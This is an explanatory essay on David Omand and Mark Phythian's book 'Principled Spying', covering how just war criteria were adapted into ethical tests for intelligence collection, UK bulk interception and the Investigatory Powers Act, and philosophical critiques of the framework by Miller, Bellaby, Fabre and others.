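# "Principled Spying" by David Omand and Mark Phythian: the ethics of secret intelligence

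## Before the book: from just war to just intelligence

*Principled Spying* (2018), by David Omand and Mark Phythian, is a book about the ethics of secret intelligence, which is information that a state secretly obtains from people who want to withhold it. Omand and Phythian write it as a debate, putting questions to each other and to the reader, and they disagree on some of the central ones. They mainly use the just war tradition, the body of moral thought on when a state may start a war and how it may fight one, and adapt its criteria into tests for intelligence operations. This adaptation had begun more than a decade before the book appeared, and Omand had taken part in it almost from the start.

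Omand is the practitioner of the pair. He joined GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, after graduating in economics in 1969, and returned in the 1990s as its director. According to *Profiles in Intelligence*, a long interview with him by Van Puyvelde (2020), he also worked in the Ministry of Defence during the Falklands and Bosnian wars, ran the Home Office as its senior civil servant, and was the first UK Security and Intelligence Coordinator from 2002 to 2005. He told Van Puyvelde that officials working on nuclear deterrence had a serious literature to study, but that the intelligence world had nothing comparable.

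Phythian is professor of politics at the University of Leicester and, according to the publisher of *Principled Spying*, coeditor of the journal *Intelligence and National Security*. He wrote *Intelligence in an Insecure World* with Peter Gill. His 2012 article *The Ethics-Intelligence Tension* is named after the problem with which he opens *Principled Spying*.

### Stealing secrets

Scholars have never agreed on what intelligence is, and in chapter 1 Phythian compares three definitions. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, said in 1998, "We steal secrets for a living." Michael Herman, a former GCHQ official, called intelligence the gathering of information, "not doing things to people", and treated covert action, such as sabotage or secret political interference, as a separate and lesser function. Gill and Phythian define intelligence more broadly, as a range of mostly secret activities,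 from choosing targets to taking action, that aim to improve security or keep power relative to competitors by giving warning of threats and opportunities. The choice of definition matters morally because Gill and Phythian's includes action, which may be offensive, while Herman's covers only work that hurts nobody, at least not directly.

Even under the narrowest of these definitions, secret intelligence needs justification because it involves taking information that its owner does not want to share. An essay published by Zócalo Public Square compares this to listening at keyholes, recruiting informers against relatives, and opening the family's mail. Phythian's opening argument also raises the problem at the level of the state. Intelligence professionals tend to see a world with no authority above states, where today's ally may be tomorrow's enemy. From the 1970s, that outlook had to coexist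 with the idea of universal human rights, which people hold against foreign states as well as their own. States also expect challenges to their legitimacy at home, so they watch some of their own citizens.

Earlier answers to this tension were short. The second Hoover Commission told the US government in 1954 that against the Soviet Union "acceptable norms of human conduct do not apply". Stansfield Turner, a former head of the CIA, proposed a milder rule in 1985: officials should approve an operation only if they feel they could defend the decision in public if it came out. Phythian points out that this is a small concession, because officials need only be convinced enough to face the criticism, even if the public would not approve. Such a test depends heavily on the person applying it, which is one reason to want a longer list.

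### The criteria and their translation

The just war tradition supplies such a list, though Bellaby (2021), in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, warns against treating the tradition as one doctrine with a single line of descent. Auten (2016), in *Just Intelligence, Just Surveillance, & the Least Intrusive Standard*, sets out the usual headings. Before a war (*jus ad bellum*), one asks whether a legitimate authority has made the decision, the cause is just, the intention is right, other means have run out, the war is likely to succeed, and the expected good outweighs the damage. During the war (*jus in bello*), each use of force must do no more harm than its purpose warrants, and soldiers must discriminate between people they may attack and people they may not. They may harm the protected group only incidentally, in an attack on a legitimate objective.

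Sir Michael Quinlan, who had been the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, applied this scheme to spying. Omand names him among the thinkers on nuclear deterrence whom officials there had to read. In a 2005 lecture at Aberystwyth University, published as an article in 2007, Quinlan coined the terms *jus ad intelligentiam*, on whether to collect secret intelligence, and *jus in intelligentia*, on how to collect it.

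On the first question Quinlan offered a spectrum, which Auten explains in another essay, *Examining Just Intelligence Theory*, for Political Theology. It runs from trade negotiations with a harmless country, which are probably not worth clandestine methods, to terrorist plans. Quinlan drew no firm line between them and instead asked whether more open methods had been considered and whether the operation would help prevent serious damage. He was more definite about methods. Lying to cover one's tracks did not trouble him, and an officer might accept secrets from a volunteer or even tempt someone into giving them up. He suggested prohibiting serious violence, or something close to it such as blackmail, against people whom the state has no right to harm. Auten complains that right intention is missing.

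Omand was working on the same problem. He gave a public lecture, *Reflections on Secret Intelligence* (2005), and in June 2006 he and Quinlan spoke at an event that the Strand Group lists as *The Ethics of Intelligence* (2006). The same year he published an article proposing ethical guidelines for secret intelligence. *The National Security Strategy* (2009), a paper he later wrote for a think tank, refers to that article and gives six guidelines for those who oversee the agencies. He argued there that because "finding out other people's secrets is going to involve breaking everyday moral rules," the public has to be able to trust that the agencies are reasonable.

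The 2009 paper covers not only agents and wiretaps but also what Omand called "protected information": airline bookings, passport data, and financial and telephone records. The police had always been able to consult such records about a named suspect. Data mining, he acknowledged, involves "examination of the innocent as well as the suspect", because the software searches everyone's records for patterns. He accepted this loss of privacy as greatly preferable to tinkering with the rule of law. His book *Securing the State* (2010) set these views within a general account of how a liberal democracy can protect itself while respecting its citizens' rights.

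Ross Bellaby considered intelligence from the perspective of the person spied on, in a doctoral thesis at Aberystwyth, *What's the Harm?* (2011), an article in 2012 and a book, *The Ethics of Intelligence* (2014). He argues that people have vital interests in physical and mental integrity, autonomy, liberty, self-worth and privacy, and that an intelligence method is harmful to the degree that it violates them. He arranges methods on a "ladder of escalation", where more severe intrusions need graver threats to justify them. An agency that does not yet know whether someone is dangerous can start low on the ladder, then climb or stop depending on what it finds. A passage from the 2012 article, quoted in *Reading notes on ethics of intelligence collection* (2013), treats personal information as the individual's property, so that merely collecting and collating it violates privacy.

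The two lists overlap without matching.

| Just war criterion | Omand's guidelines (as given in 2009) | Bellaby's principles (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Sufficient and sustainable cause, judged by the harm to national interests | A threat sufficient to justify the harm of collection |
| Right intention | Integrity of motive throughout the process | Use for the intended purpose, with no other political, economic or social aim |
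| Legitimate authority | Senior authorisation, a chain of command, oversight | An authority that represents the political community's interests |
| Proportionality | Methods in proportion to the business in hand, with minimum intrusion | Expected gains outweigh expected harm |
| Prospect of success | Acceptable risk of unintended consequences or damaging exposure | No separate principle |
| Last resort | No reasonable alternative in open or less sensitive sources | Less harmful acts before more harmful ones |
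| Discrimination | No separate guideline | Legitimate targets distinguished from illegitimate ones |

Omand's guideline on success is less about whether an operation will work than about the consequences if it goes wrong or is exposed. He had no separate rule for bystanders, an important omission when the method is searching everyone's records. The seven tests in the 2018 book fill both gaps. Bellaby also disagrees with Quinlan about structure. He argues that intelligence has no separate times of peace and war, so the principles can't be divided into those for deciding to begin and those for carrying on, and that every operation must meet all of them by itself.

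Omand and Phythian first debated the subject in print in "Ethics and Intelligence: A Debate", in the first 2013 issue of the *International Journal of Intelligence and CounterIntelligence*. The subject changed within months of the article's publication.

### How bulk access works

Bulk access means acquiring large flows or stores of data, most of it about people of no intelligence interest, to search it for specific material. In the *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), David Anderson, a barrister who was then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, explains step by step how GCHQ does this with internet traffic.

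An email crosses the internet as packets of data, which can take different routes and rejoin at the other end. The packets travel along communication links called bearers. A single transatlantic cable might contain 47 bearers, and there were about 100,000 in the world in 2015. Because nobody can predict which route a message will take, an agency has to collect many other people's traffic to intercept one person's email.

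GCHQ has access to only a tiny fraction of bearers at any time, and chooses them by the likely intelligence value of what they carry. Its systems then filter the traffic on those bearers and automatically discard a significant proportion. One kind of search uses "strong selectors", such as telephone numbers or email addresses. The system compares the traffic with a list of selectors in near real time, keeps the matches and drops everything else. Even this requires copying all the communications on the bearer, though Anderson says the system holds content for only a few seconds.

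The other kind of search is a "complex query", which combines perhaps three or four weaker clues. Combining them reduces the odds of a false positive, a person or message wrongly marked as being of interest. Complex queries run on far fewer bearers and can't keep up with the speed of the traffic, so the system applies a rough set of rules, stores what passes them, and then searches the stored material further. Anderson regards this as closer to true bulk interception, because it collects material that no selector has picked out.

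The searches still return more than analysts can read, so analysts make the final selection, using experience and judgement to pick out the most promising items. They never look at the vast majority of what GCHQ collects. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee was surprised to learn that GCHQ gets most of the value from the data surrounding a communication, such as who contacted whom, when and where, rather than from the text of messages. Such data can reveal a person's associations and habits without anyone opening a message.

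### Snowden and the British response

The public knew little of this before June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. Anderson does not condone what Snowden did and accepts that it caused damage, but he describes how the disclosures led to reform. The articles suggested that agencies were using broad powers that few people understood. Litigation followed, and the tribunal that hears complaints against the agencies indicated that some of the powers had been too inaccessible and unpredictable to meet human rights standards. The government did not admit until November 2015 that GCHQ had been obtaining telephone and internet records in bulk since at least 2001, under a vaguely worded section of a 1984 telecommunications act.

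According to Auten, the ethical literature also turned from intelligence in general to surveillance in particular. Kevin Macnish, a former GCHQ analyst, proposed a parallel pair of terms for surveillance, *jus ad speculandum* and *jus in speculando*. Bellaby later concluded that collection on the scale Snowden revealed had lacked a just cause because it did not respond to a clear and direct threat.

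As part of the official response, the Deputy Prime Minister had commissioned the Independent Surveillance Review from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. Omand sat on its panel alongside former heads of the agencies. In its report, *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, published in July 2015, the panel argued that the agencies' old licence to work in secret had been implicit, partly because the state did not officially acknowledge that they existed, and that government could no longer assume the public's consent. The panel proposed ten tests for any new law. In an essay for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Omand summarises the thinking of such inquiries as "3R": the rule of law; regulation, with judicial and parliamentary oversight; and restraint, which means respecting privacy and applying necessity and proportionality at every stage.

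The government introduced its Investigatory Powers Bill in March 2016, and in May it set up Anderson's review of the bill's four bulk powers. His team studied about 60 case studies and questioned about 85 intelligence officials. The government published the report on 19 August. Anderson found bulk interception vital, with just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reporting based on it. Bulk acquisition, the power to obtain telephone and internet records, had contributed significantly to MI5's disruption of terrorist operations, although the team saw only one case study of GCHQ's use of it. Anderson found the case for bulk personal datasets, which are large databases of personal records, "evident"; in one example they had helped MI5 find one extremist among about 27,000 people. GCHQ had never used bulk equipment interference, which is the hacking of devices on a large scale, and Anderson called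 the case for it distinct but not yet proven.

The agencies supplied the case studies, and each supposedly recorded a success. Anderson's team partly guarded against a flattering selection by reading internal documents, including ones about failures, and asking in each case whether another method would have worked. He concluded that in the great majority of cases, no other method could have replicated what the bulk power contributed. His terms of reference limited him to the operational case, a limit stressed in the Independent Reviewer's own note on the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016). In the vocabulary of just intelligence, he examined the prospect of success and much of what falls under last resort, but left proportionality to Parliament.

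Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016. Under the scheme Anderson describes, a minister must sign each bulk interception warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it. Both must consider whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and whether less intrusive means could be used instead. Omand writes in the CREST essay that the Act incorporated his general approach. He is not a neutral judge, because he sat on a panel that helped shape the Act, and the European Convention on Human Rights would have required necessity and proportionality in any case.

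## The 2018 book: a debate and seven tests

When Omand and Phythian published *Principled Spying* in 2018, Parliament had already given bulk collection a legal basis. *Principled Spying* takes up a more general problem, the "liberal dilemma of intelligence", which Michael Skerker of the US Naval Academy explains in his review of the book. Liberal states claim to respect universal human rights, but their intelligence agencies generally work for one state and, in doing so, infringe the rights of people in others.

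Omand and Phythian see liberty as dependent on security, not as an alternative to it, because people can't exercise their rights while they are under attack. But every state needs security, and one state often seems to gain it at another's expense. A wiretap that protects someone in London may intrude on someone abroad who has the same right to privacy.

The dilemma arises with allies as well as enemies. In the book's first chapter, Phythian quotes Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel, who explained in the 1960s that his country spied on its communist allies because "some fine day they may become our enemies". The dilemma also arises with a state's own citizens. Foreign and domestic intelligence increasingly overlap, especially on the internet, where foreign plotters' messages and a citizen's private messages may travel along the same cable.

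Since all states spy, Omand and Phythian look for a way of spying that suits a liberal state. According to Skerker, they point to civilian oversight, legal control, public disclosure of broad intelligence policies, and the ability to investigate abuses. These procedures probably protect citizens better than foreigners, who have no vote in the country spying on them. For foreigners, more depends on the limits an agency sets on each operation, which the seven tests address.

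### The debate

The seven chapters cover, in order, the state and the citizen, the law, just war, human agents, digital data, the use of intelligence, and oversight. Peake (2018), in *Intelligence Officer's Bookshelf*, a review column in a CIA journal, notes that Omand and Phythian exchange views in every chapter and draw to varying degrees on historical precedent. For example, Omand opens the discussion of law with Sir Francis Walsingham, who dealt with conspiracies around Elizabeth I and Mary Queen of Scots at a time when torture was common.

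The debate format sometimes makes it hard for Skerker to tell which points both men fully endorse. But it also lets each man keep his own emphasis, and the reviews show where these differ.

Phythian worries about secrecy. Joseph Goulden, who reviewed the book for the Washington Times, quotes him as calling it a requirement of effective intelligence but also "a potential obstacle to democratic legitimacy". Citizens can hardly consent or object to something they don't know about. Omand is more concerned with who makes the decision inside government. He wants ministers to use political and foreign policy judgement to assess whether an operation is wise, including whether it is ethical, and not to rely only on judges and lawyers to certify that it is legal. A minister answers to Parliament in a way that a judge does not, but this only partly meets Phythian's concern because the minister's decision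 is secret too.

Omand and Phythian are closer on the limits of legality than this suggests. Peake reports that after Omand discusses Walsingham, Phythian turns to recent interrogations and the ethical qualms about adapting the law to justify what interrogators want to do. If a government can adapt the law this way, a lawyer's approval is weak evidence that an operation is right. Omand reaches much the same view as a practitioner in his essay for CREST, where he writes that an agency should not necessarily carry out every operation that is possible and can be made lawful.

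Phythian is also troubled by informants. He documents cases from the conflict in Northern Ireland in which people working for British agencies took part in violence. In one instance, Goulden relates, this led to the murder of a police officer. Part of the difficulty is that a terrorist group may require its members to commit crimes, so an informant who refuses could lose his place or his life, and one who agrees may harm an innocent person while working for the state. Phythian cites Immanuel Kant, who accepted that there can be authority to use coercion but regarded spying as "intrinsically despicable". Omand responds by applying the just war principles to human agents. Neither man concludes that espionage is unethical in itself.

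Omand and Phythian also disagree to some extent about leaks. Peake mentions this when discussing how the public learns about digital collection, but he doesn't say what position each man takes.

### Why a list, and why only one

Zócalo Public Square's *Can Spies Be Ethical?*, a short presentation of the book's argument, describes three kinds of moral reasoning an agency could draw on. Intelligence officers naturally begin with consequences, because their work is meant to protect the public. But consequences alone might seem to justify torture if a terrorist gang were about to commit mass murder. Rules from outside the profession can block that conclusion. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture absolutely but treats privacy as a qualified right, which the authorities may limit for reasons such as national security if they act lawfully and under independent oversight. Even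 good rules are of limited use to an officer who must decide quickly in a dangerous place with no supervisor present. The state then has to rely on the officer's character, much as parents rely on their teenagers' values when they can't watch them.

Just war criteria combine elements of all three, which may be why they appeal to Omand and Phythian as a practical checklist. Weighing harms concerns consequences, sparing bystanders is a rule, and right intention is close to a virtue.

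Writers on intelligence usually keep the just war tradition's division between starting a war and fighting it. In the scheme that Scherf (2026), in *Responsible Peacemakers*, describes as typical, cause, authority, intention, necessity and last resort govern whether to spy, while discrimination and proportionality govern how. Omand and Phythian use Quinlan's two Latin terms loosely and combine the criteria, because they see no equivalent in intelligence to a declaration of war. Agencies have to collect intelligence all the time, partly to help prevent wars, so there is no single moment when a state decides to start.

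Operations also vary in size. An agency might collect signals from the entire Middle East or from one person's satellite phone, and Skerker points out that both need a just cause, a right intention and a legitimate authority. Bellaby had already argued for a single list on similar grounds.

### The tests applied to a cable

The following hypothetical case is not from the book. A British agency believes a terrorist group abroad is planning an attack. It knows the email addresses of two members and thinks their messages pass through a cable between two regions. It proposes to tap the cable, copy the traffic and search it for those addresses. Nearly everyone else whose data passes through the cable has nothing to do with the group.

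The operation first needs a just cause, which Skerker summarises as serving national security. Omand's wording in the CREST essay is tied to British law, which also allows intelligence work to prevent or detect serious crime, or to protect the country's economic well-being from outside threats. He adds that the government should publish an explanation of what it means by terms like "national security". The cable tap easily passes this test. Reading a foreign company's messages to help a British rival win a contract would be much harder to justify. But because the test refers to the interests of the spying state, it leaves the liberal dilemma largely unresolved, and the protection of foreigners depends mostly on the other six tests.

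Right intention means acting with integrity and without a hidden political agenda. It is separate from just cause because people can act for a bad reason even when a good one is available. If the minister approves the tap mainly to learn what an opposition politician is saying to friends abroad, the operation fails the test even though the terrorist threat is real. Omand also applies the test to the analysis of intelligence and its presentation to decision-makers, so an analyst who overstated what an ambiguous email showed in order to support a policy would fail too. Officers may still deceive their targets, since deception is often how they obtain secrets, but not their own government or its overseers.

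Right authority requires the level of approval to match the ethical risk, Omand's term for the chance that an operation will cause moral harm. He speaks of risk because nobody can be certain of the harm when authorising the operation. A junior officer might approve a search of public websites. Omand's example of high-level approval is the most intrusive warrants under the 2016 Act. Tapping the cable would need one of these, approved by both a minister and a judge. The judge can check whether the warrant is lawful, while the minister can also consider, say, how the country where the cable comes ashore would react if it found out. The warrant also leaves a record, so overseers can later hold someone responsible.

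In the book's tests, necessity replaces the just war requirement of last resort. A state should try the alternatives before it goes to war, but states do not "go to intelligence" in the same way, as Skerker puts it. An agency that waited for diplomacy to fail would collect intelligence too late to warn anyone. Seumas Miller's *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* contrasts war, which ought to be a last resort, with the collection and analysis of intelligence, and Scherf likewise calls continuous collection "in effect the first resort".

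Omand and Phythian therefore compare methods instead of waiting for a crisis. An operation is necessary if no other reasonable way of achieving its aim carries less ethical risk. In the cable case, the agency should consider whether the group's email provider would hand over the two accounts, or whether an ally already has the messages. Either would spare the bystanders. So would recruiting an informant inside the group, but the informant could be killed, and Phythian's Northern Irish cases show what else might go wrong. The choice is often between different kinds of harm, so the method that affects the fewest people is not always preferable. The book does apply last resort to covert actions such as sabotage and targeted killing. Skerker finds this discussion the most interesting, because a state has to judge what counts as a last resort using uncertain intelligence about a threat that has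 not fully developed.

### Ten channels and the people on them

For the test of reasonable prospect of success, Omand wants each operation to rest on sound reasoning about probabilities, rather than a hope that something will turn up. He relies on this test to stop bulk access from turning into mass surveillance or a general fishing expedition.

In 2023 he gave a figure that shows how such reasoning might go. If each fibre-optic channel has a 50% chance of carrying the traffic that an agency wants, and the agency taps ten, the operation fails only if none of the ten carries it. If the chances are independent, the probability of failure is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the probability of success is about 99.9%.

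| Channels tapped | Chance that at least one carries the messages | Gain from the last channel added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| 2 | 75% | 25 points |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

The independence condition matters because the channels can fail together. If the group has stopped using email, all ten fail, and if its provider sends everything by one route, the channels on every other route fail. If all ten always succeed or fail together, they give the same 50% chance as one channel.

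Each added channel also takes in more bystanders' data. If the channels are equally busy, the tenth exposes about as many people as the first, but it raises the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, while the first raises it by fifty. Seven channels would already give the agency a better than 99% chance. An agency that considered only its chance of success would always have a reason to tap another channel, so it needs other tests to decide when to stop.

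One of these is discrimination, which Omand applies to collateral harm, including collateral intrusion, or invading the privacy of people who are not targets. An agency must have the human and technical ability to assess and manage this risk. On the cable, a filter that keeps only messages to or from the two known addresses would discriminate well, but one that kept every message in the group's language would mostly collect those of people with no connection to terrorism. Omand and Phythian want enough filtering that analysts are likely to see only the communications of probable targets. According to Skerker, they treat this as another way to distinguish liberal states from illiberal ones. Critics dispute how much the harm to everyone else depends on whether an analyst sees their messages.

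Proportionality requires the agency to keep the ethical risks of an operation in line with the harm it is meant to prevent. For the cable, the agency would weigh the intrusion on bystanders, and the chance that someone later misuses their data, against the deaths an attack might cause and the likelihood that the messages would help to stop it. Doing nothing also has risks, and Omand cites John Stuart Mill's point that people can cause evil by inaction and are accountable for it. The result for the same cable could be different if the agency wanted to follow the construction of a foreign navy's new warship. That aim would be legitimate but less urgent, so Omand would accept less ethical risk in pursuing it.

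### The sliding scale

Discrimination and proportionality depend on each other. On Skerker's reading, Omand and Phythian seem to endorse a sliding scale on which an agency may use less harmful methods less discriminately.

He compares keeping call records, which contain nothing that anyone said, with listening to calls. Omand and Phythian regard keeping the records as a minor harm, so an agency could do it across a whole region, including for people who are only "possibly of intelligence value". Listening to one person's calls does that person much more harm, so analysts should be able to say that the target is "highly likely" to be of value. In the cable case, an agency could start with the less harmful step, searching records of contacts between the two regions, and then read the emails of the few people whom the records connect to the group.

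Bellaby's ladder of escalation is similar, but it bases the justification on the gravity of the threat. The sliding scale requires stronger grounds for thinking that a particular person is a proper target as the method becomes more intrusive. An agency that listened to an arbitrary stranger during a real emergency could meet Bellaby's requirement but not the sliding scale's.

The scale works only if the agency has ranked the harms correctly, and call records are hard to rank because they can reveal so much about a person. The agency also can't establish proportionality by looking at the harm to each person separately, because a small intrusion on each of several million people may add up to more than a serious intrusion on one.

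### Turner's test, revised

Omand and Phythian return to Stansfield Turner's rule, that officials should be able to defend their decisions in public, as a final check on particular cases. In the book's first chapter, Phythian calls this a utilitarian test of the national interest, since Turner let the importance of an operation determine which ethical compromises were acceptable. Phythian still considers it a significant advance on the view of James Angleton, a former CIA head of counterintelligence, who had told a Senate committee it was inconceivable that a secret service should have to comply with all of the government's overt orders.

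Their conclusion keeps Turner's wording and adds a condition. A convincing ethical justification, in the passage Peake quotes, "genuinely has to include the sentiment, it was the right thing to do". An official who had approved the cable tap could satisfy Turner's version by preparing a defence that the warrant was valid and the threat serious. The added condition requires the official also to believe it was right to copy the messages of all those bystanders. The appeal to sentiment seems deliberate, since Omand says in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* that he explored in the book the kind of thinking that brings hopes, fears and ethical values into a decision, alongside analysis.

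The revision makes it harder for officials to pass the test with an argument they don't believe. It doesn't deal with officials who are sincere but mistaken, as the members of the Hoover Commission may have been in 1954 when they set aside the norms of human conduct. The seven tests are more useful against such mistakes because someone else can check the answers. A judge or an inspector can find out why an official needed to tap ten channels instead of seven, but can't see whether the official felt that doing so was right.

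## Reviews and objections, 2018 to 2026

Several reviewers of *Principled Spying* in 2018 worked in or near the intelligence world. Sir John Scarlett, a former head of MI6, reviewed it for the RUSI Journal. Peake, writing in the CIA's journal, called it thoughtful and valuable and found no fault with it. He thought officers could apply its guidance to practical problems, such as whether to recruit agents by blackmail and whether to keep promises to them.

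Skerker found the book thorough and accessible. He thought a dialogue between an intelligence officer and an academic suited the subject, because a liberal state must keep negotiating the limits of its power with its citizens. But he sometimes struggled to tell which views both men endorsed, and he expected academic specialists to want more technical moral theory and to know the arguments about drone killings already. He also thought Omand was too relaxed about the storage of personal data.

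Goulden, reviewing the book for the Washington Times, called it a "civilized debate" and recommended it to professionals and general readers. He is more cynical about rules than Omand or Phythian. He thinks James Angleton had a point about overt orders, because politicians often want things done that they don't want to take responsibility for, and a rule against such things lets them deny involvement. The test of right authority partly deals with this, because a signed warrant shows who approved an operation, but it can't do much about unwritten orders.

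### First resort and last resort

Philosophers were harder on the framework itself. In *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2021), Seumas Miller of Charles Sturt University compares the conditions for a just war with their counterparts for intelligence. He finds that they often don't match, because war consists of killing and destruction, while intelligence consists of finding things out. An army can remove a threat, but an intelligence agency usually just tells the army or the police what the threat is. Some conditions do carry over, such as legitimate authority and a reasonable prospect of success, but Miller thinks they are so general that they would apply equally to a conscientious person opening a franchise business.

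He points to two mismatches in particular. First, a just war has a narrow purpose, mostly defence against attack, and it ends, whereas national security is open-ended, so an agency can easily argue that material gathered for one security purpose can be used for another. Second, a just war must be a last resort, but a government needs intelligence before it can decide whether to fight, impose sanctions or negotiate.

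Miller cites *Principled Spying* for both points. In his notes he credits Phythian with similar criticisms, refers readers to Omand's replies, and remarks that Phythian, "if not David Omand", had in effect already argued that the theory falls short. The point about last resort does little to weaken the book's argument, because Omand and Phythian had already replaced that criterion with necessity. It counts against writers who adopt the just war list unchanged.

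The point about purposes is more damaging. Omand wants governments to publish their definition of national security, but a published definition could still be broad. Miller would limit national security to serious threats to the state or its fundamental institutions. He excludes the national interest because a government might think that invading a neighbour serves it. Under his definition, an agency could probably spy to protect the country's economic well-being only if the threat endangered the state itself.

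Miller also doubts, as Bellaby does, that intelligence divides into two stages as war does. In the book, Omand suggests that the two Latin headings might relate to each other as laws relate to their application. In 2023 he drew a similar distinction between building a capability and using it. An overseas station or a system for bulk access takes years to set up and can then serve many purposes, good or bad. The first heading could therefore cover the decision to build such a capability, but that decision still looks more like deciding to maintain an army than deciding to start a war.

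### The informant and the dirty bomb

Another of Miller's objections is harder to answer because it concerns proportionality, a principle that Omand and Phythian keep. He imagines an intelligence unit that wants to know whether a terrorist group can make a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material. The unit persuades a disaffected member of the group to find out, although this puts his life at serious risk. He discovers that the group has no dirty bomb and no plans to develop one, but his questions make the group suspicious and it murders him.

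If the unit had never approached him, there would still be no bomb, and he would be alive. But the unit could not have known this, since finding out was the purpose of the mission. Miller concludes that any moral assessment made beforehand is "necessarily radically incomplete". He thinks Bellaby's ladder of escalation has the same problem, because an agency can estimate how much harm a method will do but not what the information will be worth.

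Omand's idea of ethical risk offers a partial answer, as some invented figures can show. Suppose the informant has a 20% chance of being killed, a bomb would kill 1,000 people, and if there is one, his report gives the police a 50% chance of stopping it. The mission causes 0.2 expected deaths and saves an expected 500 lives multiplied by the probability that the bomb exists. These are equal when that probability is 0.2 ÷ 500, or 0.04%.

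| Probability that the group has a bomb | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths of the informant |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.04% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.2 |

A unit with good reason to put the probability at 1% could defend its decision even after the informant's death. His report would also have been useful, since a government that knows there is no bomb needn't raid the group to look for one. But the result depends almost entirely on the probability in the first column, which the unit sent him to discover, so if the unit only guessed that probability, the result is a guess too. The calculation also treats the informant's life as one quantity among others, although the unit talked him into risking it.

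Omand accepts that such thresholds are hard to set. In 2023 he asked whether an officer should need a 50% or a 75% chance of success before approaching a potential agent, and said it was impossible to define the right figure in the abstract. He added that Iraq had shown the danger of lowering the threshold when demand for intelligence is greatest.

Miller keeps the just war principles of discrimination, proportionality and necessity but changes what they require. An officer may deliberately deceive a terrorist's innocent relative to get information, though a soldier may never deliberately kill one. He argues that necessity requires choosing a means that works and does the least harm, and that which means does the least harm depends on whose harm counts. Police officers should try to spare suspects, bystanders and themselves, while soldiers in an ambush may try to do as much harm as possible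 to the enemy. Omand and Phythian ask for the method with the least ethical risk but give no fixed rule on whose risk matters most, so their test gives incomplete guidance when an agency has to choose between tapping a cable and recruiting an informant.

### Reciprocity

Miller adds a principle that has no counterpart in the just war list. He begins with a problem close to the liberal dilemma. Under a 2008 American law, the National Security Agency needs probable cause to monitor a US citizen but not a foreigner abroad, even though privacy is supposed to be a human right. Applying police rules everywhere would be impracticable against hostile states, while wartime rules would allow far too much spying on a friendly democracy in peacetime.

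Miller's solution is reciprocity. In its backward-looking form, a state that has suffered unjustifiable espionage may spy on the culprit in return, provided that it does no more harm than it suffered and acts for national security, not for general advantage. In its forward-looking form, states answer spying with spying to give both sides a reason to agree to stop. Miller would start with the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and other liberal democracies, such as those in the EU. They would agree to spy on one another's citizens only with safeguards like those they use at home, such as reasonable suspicion and a judge's warrant. Any state that broke the agreement could expect the others to do the same to it.

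This would give a French citizen some protection from a British agency, which the test of just cause does not. But it would be difficult to enforce because states spy in secret. They may disagree about who started, and a state might have to spy on its partners to learn whether they were keeping the agreement. Miller himself doesn't expect states to reach the equilibrium soon.

Miller allows intelligence gathering against authoritarian states such as China and North Korea with few constraints if it serves national security. Scherf cites this as typical of theorists who praise democracies for respecting universal rights but give those rights less weight for people who live elsewhere. The criticism is incomplete, because Miller also requires agencies to distinguish strictly between an authoritarian government and its private citizens, whose privacy they should rarely infringe. But Scherf points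 out that officers who recruit human sources seldom target the top leadership. They usually look for fairly ordinary people who have access to information or know someone who does, and these may be private citizens. Miller's distinction can also be hard to apply. One of his referees asked whether the Chinese company Huawei was private or part of the state.

Henschke, Miller and three coauthors later developed some of these ideas in *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions* (2024). They argue that an officer's actions make moral sense only in relation to the agency that employs the officer, so one also has to ask what the agency is for and whether it deserves trust. They revise the principles of necessity and proportionality and add reciprocity and trust.

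Their opening chapter also draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "dirty hands", in which a political leader may have to do something that is right overall but still wrongs someone. In their example, the head of a domestic agency orders an officer to spy on a citizen suspected of working for a hostile neighbour. The head and the officer may both be justified, but they have still violated the citizen's privacy, and this "moral remainder" persists even though the operation was necessary. The idea complicates Omand and Phythian's version of Turner's test, in which an official should be able to say sincerely that the operation was the right thing to do. An official could pass that test and give no further thought to the people the operation had wronged.

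Henschke and colleagues rely on outside scrutiny as well as conscience. In the 1960s the FBI put Martin Luther King under surveillance and sent him threatening letters suggesting that he kill himself. A congressional inquiry condemned this in 1976, eight years after King's death. Henschke and colleagues still take the case as evidence that democracies can hold their agencies to account.

### Rights or a code

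Cécile Fabre, a philosopher who had commended *Principled Spying*, starts from individual rights instead of the just war tradition in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022). She argues that espionage is justified only to prevent violations of fundamental moral rights, which are rights to the freedoms and resources people need for a flourishing life. It must also be necessary, proportionate and likely to work. When it meets these conditions, a government may have a duty to spy. For example, leaders who send drones over foreign territory without first finding out who is there wrong both the civilians who die and the operators who unknowingly kill them.

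Omand found the argument for a duty compelling. He and Fabre also agree on most of the conditions, but disagree about where they come from and how to use them. Fabre doesn't think the just war framework helps decisively, partly because states spy in peacetime as well as in war. She treats necessity and proportionality as conditions for harming anyone, in any setting. She also considers the justice of the policy that the intelligence serves to be crucial. In her view, a state must not spy to help an unjust attack succeed, though it may have a duty to find out whether a building is civilian so that it can avoid bombing it.

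Omand's main objection, published in 2023, is that an officer often can't tell whether a policy is just. He imagines an MI6 head of station in a hostile capital who must decide at once whether to approve an operation. She may not know how ministers will use the intelligence, and even a well-meant policy can have unexpected effects. He compares Fabre's categories to those of economists, whose models can be logical and still give results that don't fit the real economy. He thinks an officer under pressure needs a short code and that the just war principles provide one. He also wants the public to accept the code through democratic debate, so that Parliament can hold the agencies to it.

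He also thought Fabre's approach was too absolute. Principles drawn from the just war tradition can permit different decisions in peace and in a war for national survival, and can change as moral thinking develops. He asked whether her account required a state to wait until someone had violated rights before spying on that person.

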